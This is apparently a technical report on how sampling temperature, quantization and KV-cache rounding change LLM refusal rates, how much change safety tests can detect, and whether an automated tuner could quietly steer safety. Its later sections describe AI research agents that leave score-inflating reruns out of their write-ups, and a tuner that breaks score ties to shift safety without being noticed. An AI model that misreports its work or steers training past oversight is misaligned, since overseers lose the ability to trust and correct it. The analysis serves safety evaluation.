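After a model is trained, whoever runs it sets the temperature, decides which unlikely tokens to exclude and writes the *system prompt* (standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message). They often also store the model at lower numerical precision to save memory. Any of these choices can change how often the model refuses requests.

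### One refusal at three temperatures

Suppose that only two opening tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal, with raw score $z_r$, and one that begins a compliant answer, with raw score $z_c$. At temperature $T$, the chance of complying is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_c/T}}{e^{z_c/T}+e^{z_r/T}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{(z_r-z_c)/T}}$$

If a user asks $n$ times and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one compliant answer is $1-(1-p)^n$. With a refusal token that scores 3 higher, the two formulas give:

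| Temperature | One attempt | Ten attempts | A hundred attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4% | 13% | 75% |
| 1.0 | 4.7% | 38% | 99% |
| 1.3 | 9.0% | 61% | over 99.9% |

A test that samples one answer per prompt estimates the first column. A persistent user faces the others.

Raising the temperature moves the chance of complying towards one half, whether it starts above or below that. On a prompt where the compliance token's logit is 3 higher than the refusal token's, going from 0.7 to 1.3 lowers that chance from about 99 to 91 per cent. Over a mixed set of prompts, the increases and decreases partly cancel, so the average compliance rate may hardly change even though the model becomes less consistent on individual prompts.

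The two-token example also leaves out top-p, which can make the effect of temperature abrupt. With top-p at 0.95 and $T = 1$, the refusal token's probability of 95.3 per cent already meets the threshold, so the program discards the compliance token and the model always refuses. At $T = 1.3$ the refusal token's probability is only 91.0 per cent, so the program keeps the compliance token and samples it 9.0 per cent of the time.

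Real models also have many ways to begin a refusal. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts it refuses at temperature zero. At $T = 2$, 43 per cent of its samples departed from the original opening within four tokens, but about half of those only worded the refusal differently. Very high temperatures can also garble the text. With Llama-3.1-8B's default top-p of 0.9, an automatic check flagged 70.5 per cent of answers as garbled at $T = 1.5$ and nearly all of them at $T = 2$, so the researchers had to use a different rule for excluding unlikely tokens.

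Their results also show that putting an average rate into the repeated-sampling formula can overestimate how many prompts will get a non-refusal. At $T = 1$, Llama-3.1-8B failed to repeat its refusal in about 1.3 per cent of samples. If every prompt carried that risk, about 12 per cent of prompts would get at least one non-refusal in ten attempts. The actual share was 3 per cent, because the failures were concentrated in a few borderline prompts. Across the seven models that Howard and colleagues tested, this share ranged from 3 to 17 per cent at $T = 1$ and from 15 to 38 per cent at $T = 2$. Some of the refused prompts were harmless, so not every non-refusal was unsafe.

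### How often the decision flips

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four chat models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt under 20 sampling configurations, made up of four temperatures with five seeds each, and a judge model labelled the answers as refusals, partial answers or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 per cent of prompts got more than one label. The table gives the share that did so when only the seed changed:

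| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

Larsen attributes the flips at temperature zero to small rounding differences on graphics processors. Qwen 2.5 produced identical text with all five seeds for only 18 per cent of prompts.

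Many of the flips are between refusal and a partial answer, which is less alarming than a change from refusal to compliance. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average flip rate from 25 to 11 per cent. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, while none of the 15 prompts about self-harm was unstable by Larsen's criterion. Larsen also switched off top-p, so the model could choose unlikely tokens that many products exclude.

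Larsen reports that the model complied at least once in 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. In those 454, a user needs a median of two attempts to get a compliant answer. In the other 87 per cent, 20 attempts produced no compliance.

Average compliance did not rise consistently with temperature. For Llama 3.1, it was lowest at $T = 1$, at 3.0 per cent, possibly because some answers were too incoherent to be useful. Similarly, *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026), a study of nine models, found that as many as 53 per cent of decisions flipped at $T = 1$ in the more vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly.

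### Reasoning models, and models that barely respond

Models that write a long chain of thought can also become less safe at higher temperatures. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling settings of two such models, versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They sampled five answers to each harmful prompt. For the smaller model, the share of prompts for which all five answers were safe fell from 30 per cent to below 20 per cent as the temperature rose to 1.2.

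Changing top-p, or top-k (which keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens), made no significant difference. This seems at odds with the two-token example, where top-p controlled whether the model could comply. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model reaches its decision over hundreds of tokens, so excluding a few unlikely ones at each step rarely determines the outcome.

Temperature has no visible effect on some models. Qwen 3's flip rate was almost the same at temperatures of 0.3 and 1 in Larsen's test, and Fraser and colleagues saw no effect on their Mistral-based models. The reasoning model QwQ gave safe answers to 97.1 per cent of direct harmful requests at temperature zero and 97.0 per cent at its default of 0.7, although Jiang and colleagues used a smaller set of prompts for the second figure. A model that refuses by a wide margin should behave like this. In the two-token example,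 a score gap of 10 leaves only about a 0.05 per cent chance of complying at $T = 1.3$.

Larsen's experiment and Jiang and colleagues' temperature sweep both show that temperature can change a model's safety behaviour. Neither includes a capability score, so they don't show whether a developer watching a benchmark would have noticed the change.

### Rounding the weights

*Quantization* stores a model's weights with fewer bits. Cutting each weight from 16 bits to 4, for example, reduces the memory needed to about a quarter. Four bits allow only 16 different values, so the program rounds each weight to the nearest one. Several studies of quantization measure both safety and capability.

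Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 51 combinations of model and format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while refusal of harmful requests fell by at least 12 percentage points. Six of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods, on Llama and Mistral models:

| Model | Method | Change in text quality | Change in refusal |
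|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |

The quality score here is BERTScore, which measures how closely an answer resembles a reference text and can be misleading. *Technical Report 125 v3*, an account of the same measurements, attributes the smallest model's apparent gains to degenerate, repetitive output. That model's large loss of refusals is therefore part of a general breakdown that BERTScore did not detect. The first four rows are better evidence that safety changed without a general breakdown. Milder formats had much smaller effects, and none of those using roughly 5 bits or more per weight changed the refusal rate, as scored by a judge model, by more than 3 points.

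In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) examined three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters more closely. The original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts, and the 4-bit version complied with 34.8 per cent. The 4-bit version also refused harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak more often, by 5.7 percentage points, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-3B, however, was more likely than the original to produce harmful content in a different test. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original.

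To find out whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, Kaya built further versions of the two models with weights

$$W' = W + aE$$

where $W$ is the original weights and $E$ is the rounding error. Setting $a = 1$ reproduces the 4-bit model, and $a = -1$ reverses every error. In both models behaviour changed almost in proportion to $a$, and the estimated effect switched sign when the error did. Random errors of the same size moved the models by several points in either direction but averaged close to zero. This is what the straight-line picture of small changes predicts.

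The version of Llama with half the rounding error is the clearest case of safety changing on its own. Its rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 percentage points, while its perplexity on the original model's harmless answers rose by only about 0.5 per cent, compared with about 4 per cent for the full 4-bit version. However, Kaya did not run a task benchmark, and nobody releases models with half the rounding error.

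An 8-bit copy, which is a useful control, changed the judge's label on 3 to 10 per cent of answers in the test with supplied openings, but the changes went in both directions and the overall rates did not change significantly. Someone who compared only a few prompts could easily have mistaken these changes for an effect on safety.

The two studies disagree about Llama-3.2-3B. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal by more than 20 points, while in Kaya's test AWQ made no clear difference and GPTQ made the model comply slightly less. One study used direct requests and the other used jailbreaks. They also used different quantized files, and if the pattern of rounding errors determines the effect, two copies with the same label can behave differently. Kaya therefore recommends comparing every quantized copy with its own original.

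### Rounding the cache

Settings that leave a model's weights unchanged can still make it refuse less often. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a *key-value cache*, which takes up most of the memory in long conversations. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, rounded only these stored numbers in 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters and counted how many refusals turned into compliance.

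With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals while its perplexity rose by 3 per cent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, refusal and capability collapsed together, and perplexity was already 1,803 times its normal value at 6 bits. In contrast to Mistral, Llama-3.1 lost only 1.7 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits, although its perplexity had risen to 31. No single precision was safe for every model, and a small reduction in precision could sharply reduce refusals. Gemma-2 lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 per cent at 2 bits.

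Xu and colleagues attribute the differences to where a model stores the information it needs to refuse. In the simplest scheme, all the numbers in a layer share one rounding grid, and the largest numbers set its spacing. If the values span a range of 30, four bits divide that range into 15 steps of 2, so a component that only varies between −0.9 and 0.9 rounds to zero everywhere. If refusal depends on such a component, the model can lose its ability to refuse while perplexity hardly changes, because perplexity reflects everything the model writes. In that case, giving each component its own grid restores much of the lost refusal, but it helps much less if refusal depends on the large components or on many layers at once.

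### Settings that can change after the test

Developers can restore an earlier temperature or system prompt within minutes, but they have to train again to undo the effect of a learning rate. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt first. Undoing quantization requires the original weights, because the quantized copy doesn't contain the digits lost in rounding.

These settings are also easier to study than learning rates or data mixtures, where differences between training runs complicate comparisons. Kaya could give the same prompts to the original model and to each altered version.

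The person who tests a model may not be the one who chooses its settings. Larsen used no system prompt, while most products have one. The default temperatures of the reasoning models in Jiang and colleagues' study ranged from 0.6 to 1, and people who download an open model can choose any value. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya points out, and third parties often make them. A safety result therefore applies to a model together with its settings, and an operator who changes the settings needs to repeat the test.

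Operators can sometimes keep a risky setting and remove most of its effect. Howard and colleagues' method first generates a few tokens at temperature zero. If they match a known refusal opening, the program finishes that refusal and returns it. Otherwise it discards the tokens and samples at the chosen temperature. At $T = 2$, the method raised the share of refusals that the models kept from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent and added only 2 to 4 per cent to the typical response time for other prompts. It can't help with harmful requests that the model already answers at temperature zero.

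## How large a change a safety test can detect

Repeating a safety test after changing a setting will usually give a slightly different score, even if the change had no effect. The score depends on which prompts were chosen, and the model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Judge models also differ in how they grade the same answer, and a single judge sometimes grades it differently when run again. If the change involved new training, the random seed used in training also affects the score.

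Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the uncertainty in such scores into parts. A simplified version, with a term added for the training seed, is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat S) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{R}$$

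for a test with $n$ prompts, $K$ sampled answers to each, $J$ judge models and $R$ training runs. Adding prompts shrinks only the first two terms. An error bar calculated from the number of prompts alone therefore keeps shrinking while the uncertainty from the judge and the seed stays the same. Messing found this in data from Chatbot Arena. With one judge, one wording of its instructions and 2,000 comparisons, intervals that should have contained the average verdict of a larger panel 95 per cent of the time did so only 78 per cent of the time.

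### How many prompts

Suppose a new setting raises the share of unsafe answers from 5 to 8 per cent. A tester wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise (the test's *power*) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. Leaving the judge and the seed aside, and with one answer per prompt, each model needs

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[\,0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.08 \times 0.92\,\big]}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}055$$

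independent prompts. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. The same formula gives very different numbers for other changes:

| Unsafe answers before | After | Prompts needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 8,150 |
| 5% | 8% | 1,055 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 |
| 45% | 48% | 4,330 |
| 0.4% | 0.9% | 4,050 |

Detecting a three-point rise takes four times as many prompts when the model starts near 45 per cent, because yes-or-no results vary most when both outcomes are about equally likely. The rates in the last row are typical of those reported for emergent misalignment in open models, and studies that ask only a handful of questions use far too few prompts to detect them.

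The 440 prompts in SORRY-Bench are enough to detect a doubling from 5 to 10 per cent, but a test using them would miss a rise from 5 to 8 per cent more than half the time. Two models that both score 5 per cent on those prompts could still have true rates almost three points apart. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore recommends reporting any "no change" result with the size of change the test could have missed. Kaplan's own set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points.

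The formula also requires the prompts to be independent. Kaplan asked most questions in six different wordings, and because a model tends to answer all six alike, the variance of a comparison was up to three times what the number of answers would suggest. At three times the variance, a test that would otherwise need 1,055 prompts needs more than 3,000. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a larger effect on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The correct standard error was three times the naive one, which makes the variance nine times as large. Many jailbreak collections have the same problem because they combine a few hundred requests with a limited number of templates.

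### Giving both models the same prompts

The calculation assumes that each model is tested on a separate set of prompts. If both models answer the same prompts, the tester can compare them prompt by prompt, which largely cancels out differences in prompt difficulty.

Suppose 3 per cent of prompts get an unsafe answer from both models, 2 per cent only from the old model and 5 per cent only from the new one. The rates are still 5 and 8 per cent, but only the 7 per cent of prompts on which the models differ add noise. The bracket in the formula falls from 0.121 to 0.069, so about 600 prompts are enough. The more the two models' failures overlap, the fewer prompts the test needs. Chang and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run fail on nearly the same jailbreaks, so this method should work well for comparing settings applied to one starting model.

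Randomness in the answers limits how much pairing helps. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, even two identical copies will often disagree on it. Larsen classed about one in seven harmful prompts as unstable. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the effect of pairing and averaging on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowers that to 8 points, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

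However, sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't show how a model responds to other prompts. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat real users needs the second figure, and an error bar calculated only from reruns of the benchmark is too small for it.

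Miller also warns against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the behaviour being tested. Suppose a model answers each harmful prompt unsafely one time in five, but a refusal is always its most likely answer. At temperature zero, it would refuse every prompt and get a perfect score.

### The judge

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same item even at temperature zero, although some testers assume it cannot. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, tested this with aisev, the open-source test code of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The code did not set a temperature for its judge, so the provider's default of 1.0 applied. Over 20 identical runs, some borderline items got a different verdict up to about half the time. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the problem, but the verdict still changed on one or two of seven borderline items,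 even when Tamba forced the judge to take the most likely token at every step. Some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, no longer accept a temperature setting.

Tamba's figures concern borderline items, so they don't show how much a whole test's score would change. Most answers are easier to judge. When Kaplan's judge labelled 600 answers a second time, 98.5 per cent of the labels stayed the same. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

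Random errors by the judge average out over many prompts, but they increase the number of prompts a test needs. If a judge gets 5 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random, true rates of 5 and 8 per cent appear as 9.5 and 12.2 per cent. The difference shrinks and the noise grows, so the tester needs about 2,080 prompts instead of 1,055 to detect it. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 increased the spread of repeated scores for the same answer from 0.07 to 1.01, but the average scores ranked the answers just as well.

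If one judge is consistently stricter than another, adding more prompts does not remove the difference between their scores. Messing had three judges score 141 answers from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and found that differences between judges accounted for about 73 per cent of the variance in the average score. Using three judges and three wordings of the instructions cut the standard error by 49 per cent compared with one of each.

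Kaplan attributes only 2 to 16 per cent of the noise to the judge and recommends more questions instead of a better judge. This seems to be the opposite of Messing's conclusion, but Kaplan measured how often one judge contradicts itself, while Messing measured how much several judges disagree. Schreiber and Goldstein checked both. Their judge gave 94 per cent of answers the same score on a second pass but agreed only moderately with a second judge.

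The purpose of the test determines which kind of error matters. When a developer compares two models using the same judge, most of the judge's bias cancels out if it is equally strict with both. The bias remains if the new setting changes the style of the answers in a way the judge handles badly, such as when a keyword rule misses indirect refusals.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) measured how much attack success rates vary when testers repeat an attack or a judgment. Raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 lowered the measured rate by 15 to 54 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, although the paper's introduction describes the effect as an increase. The largest fall, from 86 to 32 per cent, occurred under a rule that counts an attack as successful only if the judge calls the answer harmful ten times in a row. This rule greatly magnifies the judge's inconsistency,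 because an answer that the judge calls harmful 90 per cent of the time would meet it only 35 per cent of the time.

In tests by Monteuuis and colleagues, changing the random seed of the attack moved its success rate by up to 20 percentage points in most cases and by 50 in one. They used only ten prompts, so one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points. If each prompt had an even chance of success, the highest and lowest of five runs would differ by about 35 points on average. Their seed results are therefore better evidence that very small tests are unreliable than that the seed has a large effect.

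### One run per setting

A test on thousands of prompts can precisely measure the difference between two models, but it can't show whether the difference came from the setting or the training seed. Suppose the unsafe rate varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, and a developer trains one model at each of two learning rates and tests each on 1,055 prompts. The smallest effect of the learning rate that the test can reliably detect is about five points, instead of the three it would be if the seed had no effect. With unlimited prompts, it would still be about four points, or 2.8 if the developer trained two models at each learning rate.

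In practice the developer doesn't know the standard deviation in advance and can't estimate it from one run per setting. A measured difference of three points could then come from the learning rate, the seeds or both. Two or three runs per setting still give only a rough estimate, so the smallest change the test can really detect is larger than these figures.

The variation between seeds also depends on which behaviour is measured. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes on an 8-billion-parameter model. The largest gap between seeds was 2.3 points for unsafe answers to harmful requests and 8.0 points for unnecessary refusals. A three-point change would therefore exceed the largest gap between seeds for unsafe answers but not for unnecessary refusals.

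### What the test leaves out

None of these calculations covers behaviour that the prompts never test. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark that contains no coded hate speech, so its estimates would be "precise and incomplete". Survey researchers call this *coverage error*, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not reduce it.

Safety properties can change separately, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the others. In at least six of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs on insecure code, truthfulness fell significantly but alignment did not. GPT-4o's refusal rate hardly changed after the same training, but its score on a deception test worsened by 23.1 points.

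Combining many properties into one score can hide a large change in one of them. In a preliminary test, Kaplan fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on harmful medical advice and measured seven properties. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but the model's tendency to decline extra resources or power for itself fell by about 18 points. Kaplan chose that property for further study because it had moved so much, and choosing a property for that reason tends to exaggerate the effect. However, the tendency still fell by 12 points on a new set of questions.

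A test can also miss a change because it uses only one configuration. Kaplan trained another version of the model on data in which three quarters of the answers were harmful. When this version reasoned before answering, it scored within three points of a version trained only on correct advice on the measure of self-interest. With reasoning switched off, it scored 30 points worse. The narrow error bar was accurate for the configuration Kaplan had tested, but it would have misled an operator who turned reasoning off to save money.

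Two tests of the same property can disagree. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench and less safe on another set of harmful requests. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Kaplan's judges rated most of the questions as looking like test questions, but the most artificial-looking ones showed no more or less change than the others.

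Testing more properties improves coverage but raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that compares models and corrects for this across all the comparisons a tester makes. Under a simple correction for ten properties, detecting a rise from 5 to 8 per cent in any one of them takes about 1,790 prompts instead of 1,055. A developer with a fixed budget can therefore test more properties only by testing each one less precisely.

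### Changed, caused or intended

When two safety scores differ, we can ask separately whether the model's behaviour has changed, whether this setting changed it, and whether someone intended the change.

A tester can find out whether behaviour has changed by giving the old and new models the same prompts, using the same judge and collecting enough answers. Variation between training runs doesn't matter for this comparison, because users will get this particular new model. Running the old model twice helps as a check. Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of model and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two runs appeared to differ for two combinations, about as many as chance would produce. Results for one unchanged model also differed by up to about three points between rented servers, so both models should run on the same server.

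To show that a particular setting caused the change, researchers need models that differ only in that setting, with several seeds for each value. In Kaplan's experiment, fine-tuning Llama on *correct* medical advice lowered its refusal of harmful requests by 19 points. Anyone who compared the model trained on harmful advice with only the original model would have wrongly attributed this damage to the harmful content. GPT-4o's behaviour clearly changed after OpenAI updated it in April 2025, but the cause is still uncertain because the company altered several things at once.

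Readers cannot tell from a safety score whether the developer intended the change. A developer might raise the learning rate to finish training sooner or to weaken the model's refusals, and the model would be the same either way. Evidence of intent has to come from how the developer chose the setting, including which alternatives they tried, which scores they had seen, and what reasons they recorded at the time.

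## Whether an automated tuner could steer behaviour unnoticed

Many developers now leave the choice of settings to a *tuner*, a program or AI agent that proposes settings, trains a model with them and keeps whatever scores best. When several settings score equally well, the resulting models may still differ in safety. A tuner that always broke such ties in the same direction could change a model's behaviour without changing its score.

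### From grid search to research agents

All tuners repeat the same loop. If $H_{t-1}$ is the record of settings tried so far and their scores, step $t$ is

$$h_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid H_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = M(h_t) + \text{noise}, \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(h_t, y_t)\}$$

where $\pi$ is the tuner's rule for proposing the next settings $h_t$, and $y_t$ is the score of the model trained with them. Grid search works through every combination on a fixed list, and random search draws combinations at random. Bayesian methods learn from the record as they go. A common one, the tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), divides past trials into good and bad ones and proposes settings that are common among the good and rare among the bad.

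These classical programs receive only settings and scores. Without a safety score, they can break a tie in favour of a less safe model only by accident. An AI research agent also reads the training code and error messages, can often run the trained model and read its answers, and may have learned from its own training data what researchers have published about learning rates and refusal.

Companies already use such agents on real models. *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (Ray, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at LinkedIn that typically trains four variants at a time, compares them with the current best on one primary metric, and keeps the current best if none beats it. The loop improved the held-out score of 28 of 100 production pipelines. In research, *AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that its agents improved on 105 published models, taking about five hours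 for each. One of the agents enforces "red lines" against false gains, such as those from test-data leaks. These rules protect the validity of the score, so a genuine gain that came with fewer refusals would presumably pass.

Most of those models aren't chat assistants, but agents also tune chat assistants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol identified training configurations and ran post-training for Luna, although an OpenAI employee later qualified the claim.

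*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark, gave agents ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small base model's score on a single test. The agents chose the data, the method and every setting. In one trace, Claude Opus 4.5 first tried two epochs on 203,178 coding examples with a batch size of 4. That run timed out, so the agent switched to one epoch on 20,000 examples with a batch size of 8, and later to two epochs on up to 30,000. The model's coding accuracy rose from 0 to 37.3 per cent. The agent made these changes to finish in time, but batch size, epochs and data can all affect refusal, which none of the benchmark's seven target tests measures.

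### What agents do with a score

The largest public record of an agent-run search suggests that near-ties in score are common. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments that two agents ran over 27 days to build a collision detector for dashcam videos. The agents could vary the architecture, the loss and the training settings. Architecture explained 94 per cent of the variance in score, and differences within an architecture explained the other 6 per cent. On a second dataset, architecture explained 75 per cent.

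Li's main conclusion is that the agents did real design work and didn't just adjust numbers. After 50 experiments, their search reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for random search. TPE did slightly better still, but it could choose only from configurations the agents had already proposed. For the question of steering, the 6 per cent matters more. Once the architecture is fixed, many settings give similar scores, so the score doesn't determine which one to choose. But scores varied enormously between architectures, so 6 per cent of the variance could still exceed run-to-run noise.

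Other agents have mostly tuned numerical settings. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made most of their gains by shortening training, which every run cut from 10.5 epochs to between 9.0 and 9.75. In a language model, the length of training can determine whether emergent misalignment appears.

An agent will also optimize a badly designed score without objecting. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes running agents on Amazon's book recommendations for twelve weeks and more than 220 experiments. The team used a method popularized by Andrej Karpathy, in which a language model edits a training script and keeps the edits that improve a score. One system sorted books into nested groups and was scored on how similar the books in each group were. The agent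 raised the score by creating very fine groups, many of which contained a single book. Engineers had to limit the number of levels and add a measure of whether the groups were usable. Even then, none of 15 runs met all three of their criteria.

Chandran and colleagues call this *metric fixation*. The agent pursues the metric faithfully but "never questions whether it is the right metric", so a developer shouldn't expect an agent tuning for coding accuracy to mention that refusals have fallen. The same report gives good examples of near-ties. In one run, five attempts in a row scored within a band of ±0.008, and in another, four values of a single setting gave results within 0.01 of each other.

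Developers also can't rely on an agent's own summary of its work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's produced no improvement. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. Their transcripts show they recognized this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them in its own.

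Some agents handle chance variation well when the rules reward it. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs in which 18 models tuned the optimizer, schedule and initial weights of a small language model. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe on eight fixed seeds, and a program it couldn't edit checked the average. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the noise itself instead of accepting the estimate it was given, and these runs tended to rank near the top. Agents that can detect small differences in loss could probably do the same for refusal.

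### Three kinds of tuner

An *indifferent* tuner chooses settings without regard to safety. It may still return a less safe model, because the settings that score best may also happen to weaken refusals. Over many tuning jobs, though, these accidental effects should make some models safer and others less safe.

A *misdirected* tuner also takes no account of safety, but its score happens to reward worse behaviour, so its errors all go in that direction without any hidden aim. In the DataRx team's comparison, for example, task accuracy was usually higher at the learning rate that did more damage to safety. When models are trained on flawed advice, the lowest training loss tends to go with the most misalignment.

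A tuner has a *preference* if, among settings with equal scores, it consistently chooses those that produce a certain behaviour. The term implies nothing about feelings. The preference may come from an instruction, the programmer or the agent's own training, and it may be for safer behaviour. To choose this way, the tuner needs some information about the behaviour. Someone has to supply that information to a classical search program, but an agent that can run the trained model could collect it itself.

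### How far selection can move safety

Suppose a search has produced $n$ settings with the same headline score. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the safety property across the settings the tuner might propose, and $\rho$ its correlation with the headline metric. Among settings with equal scores, the standard deviation falls to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. If the tuner picks the setting with the most extreme safety value, the expected shift from the average of the tied settings is

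$$\Delta S \approx \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;E_n$$

where $E_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The square root has the same role as the sine in the gradient calculation, and it is just as forgiving. A correlation of 0.3 removes only 5 per cent of the effect, and a correlation of 0.8 still leaves 60 per cent.

With $\sigma = 3$ percentage points, $\rho = 0.3$ and $n = 20$, for which $E_n$ is about 1.87, the shift is 5.3 points. This assumes the tuner measures safety perfectly. Its *reliability* $q$ is the share of the variance in its measurements that reflects real differences between the tied settings. When $q$ is below 1, the most extreme measurement is partly luck, and the real shift is multiplied by $\sqrt{q}$. With $q = 0.5$, it is 3.8 points. The tuner would measure a shift of about 7.6 points, because picking the most extreme measurement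 exaggerates the shift.

| Tied settings | Expected maximum $E_n$ | Shift with perfect measurement | Shift with reliability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

Most of the effect comes from the first few tied settings. Going from 20 to 1,000 adds only four points, so a bigger search budget gives a tuner with a preference little extra influence over the model's behaviour.

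A reliability of 0.5 doesn't require a good test. It means that the noise is as large as the real differences, here about 2.9 points. If 5 per cent of answers are unsafe, roughly 60 independent prompts per setting achieve this, and if 45 per cent are unsafe, about 300 do. (Both figures ignore errors by the judge.)

The formula treats the settings as independent draws from a bell curve, but real searches often try neighbouring values that produce similar models. If the safety values of every pair of tied settings have a correlation of 0.5, the 5.3 points fall to 3.8 even with perfect measurement. The formula also assumes exact ties in the true score. Real ties are approximate, and a tuner that is allowed to give up a little of the score can shift safety behaviour slightly further.

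The value of $\sigma$ matters most, and nobody has measured it for a typical search. A $\sigma$ of three points is close to the variation Chang and colleagues found between pretraining runs on the same data. In some experiments, the learning rate and the choice of safety examples changed safety by much more. Rare settings can also fall far outside any bell curve, as some 4-bit copies did. But a search confined to settings that hardly affect refusal might have a $\sigma$ below one point. The 5.3 points therefore illustrate the scale and are not an estimate for any actual system.

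A misdirected tuner calls for a different formula. It picks the highest headline score of $n$ settings that aren't tied, and safety moves with the score by $\rho\,\sigma E_n$ on average. Under the same assumptions, the three tuners compare as follows:

| Tuner | Choice among 20 settings | Average shift | Standard deviation between jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Random, among ties | 0 | 2.9 points |
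| Misdirected | Highest headline score | 1.7 points | 2.9 |
| With a preference | Most extreme safety value, among ties | 5.3 | 1.5 |

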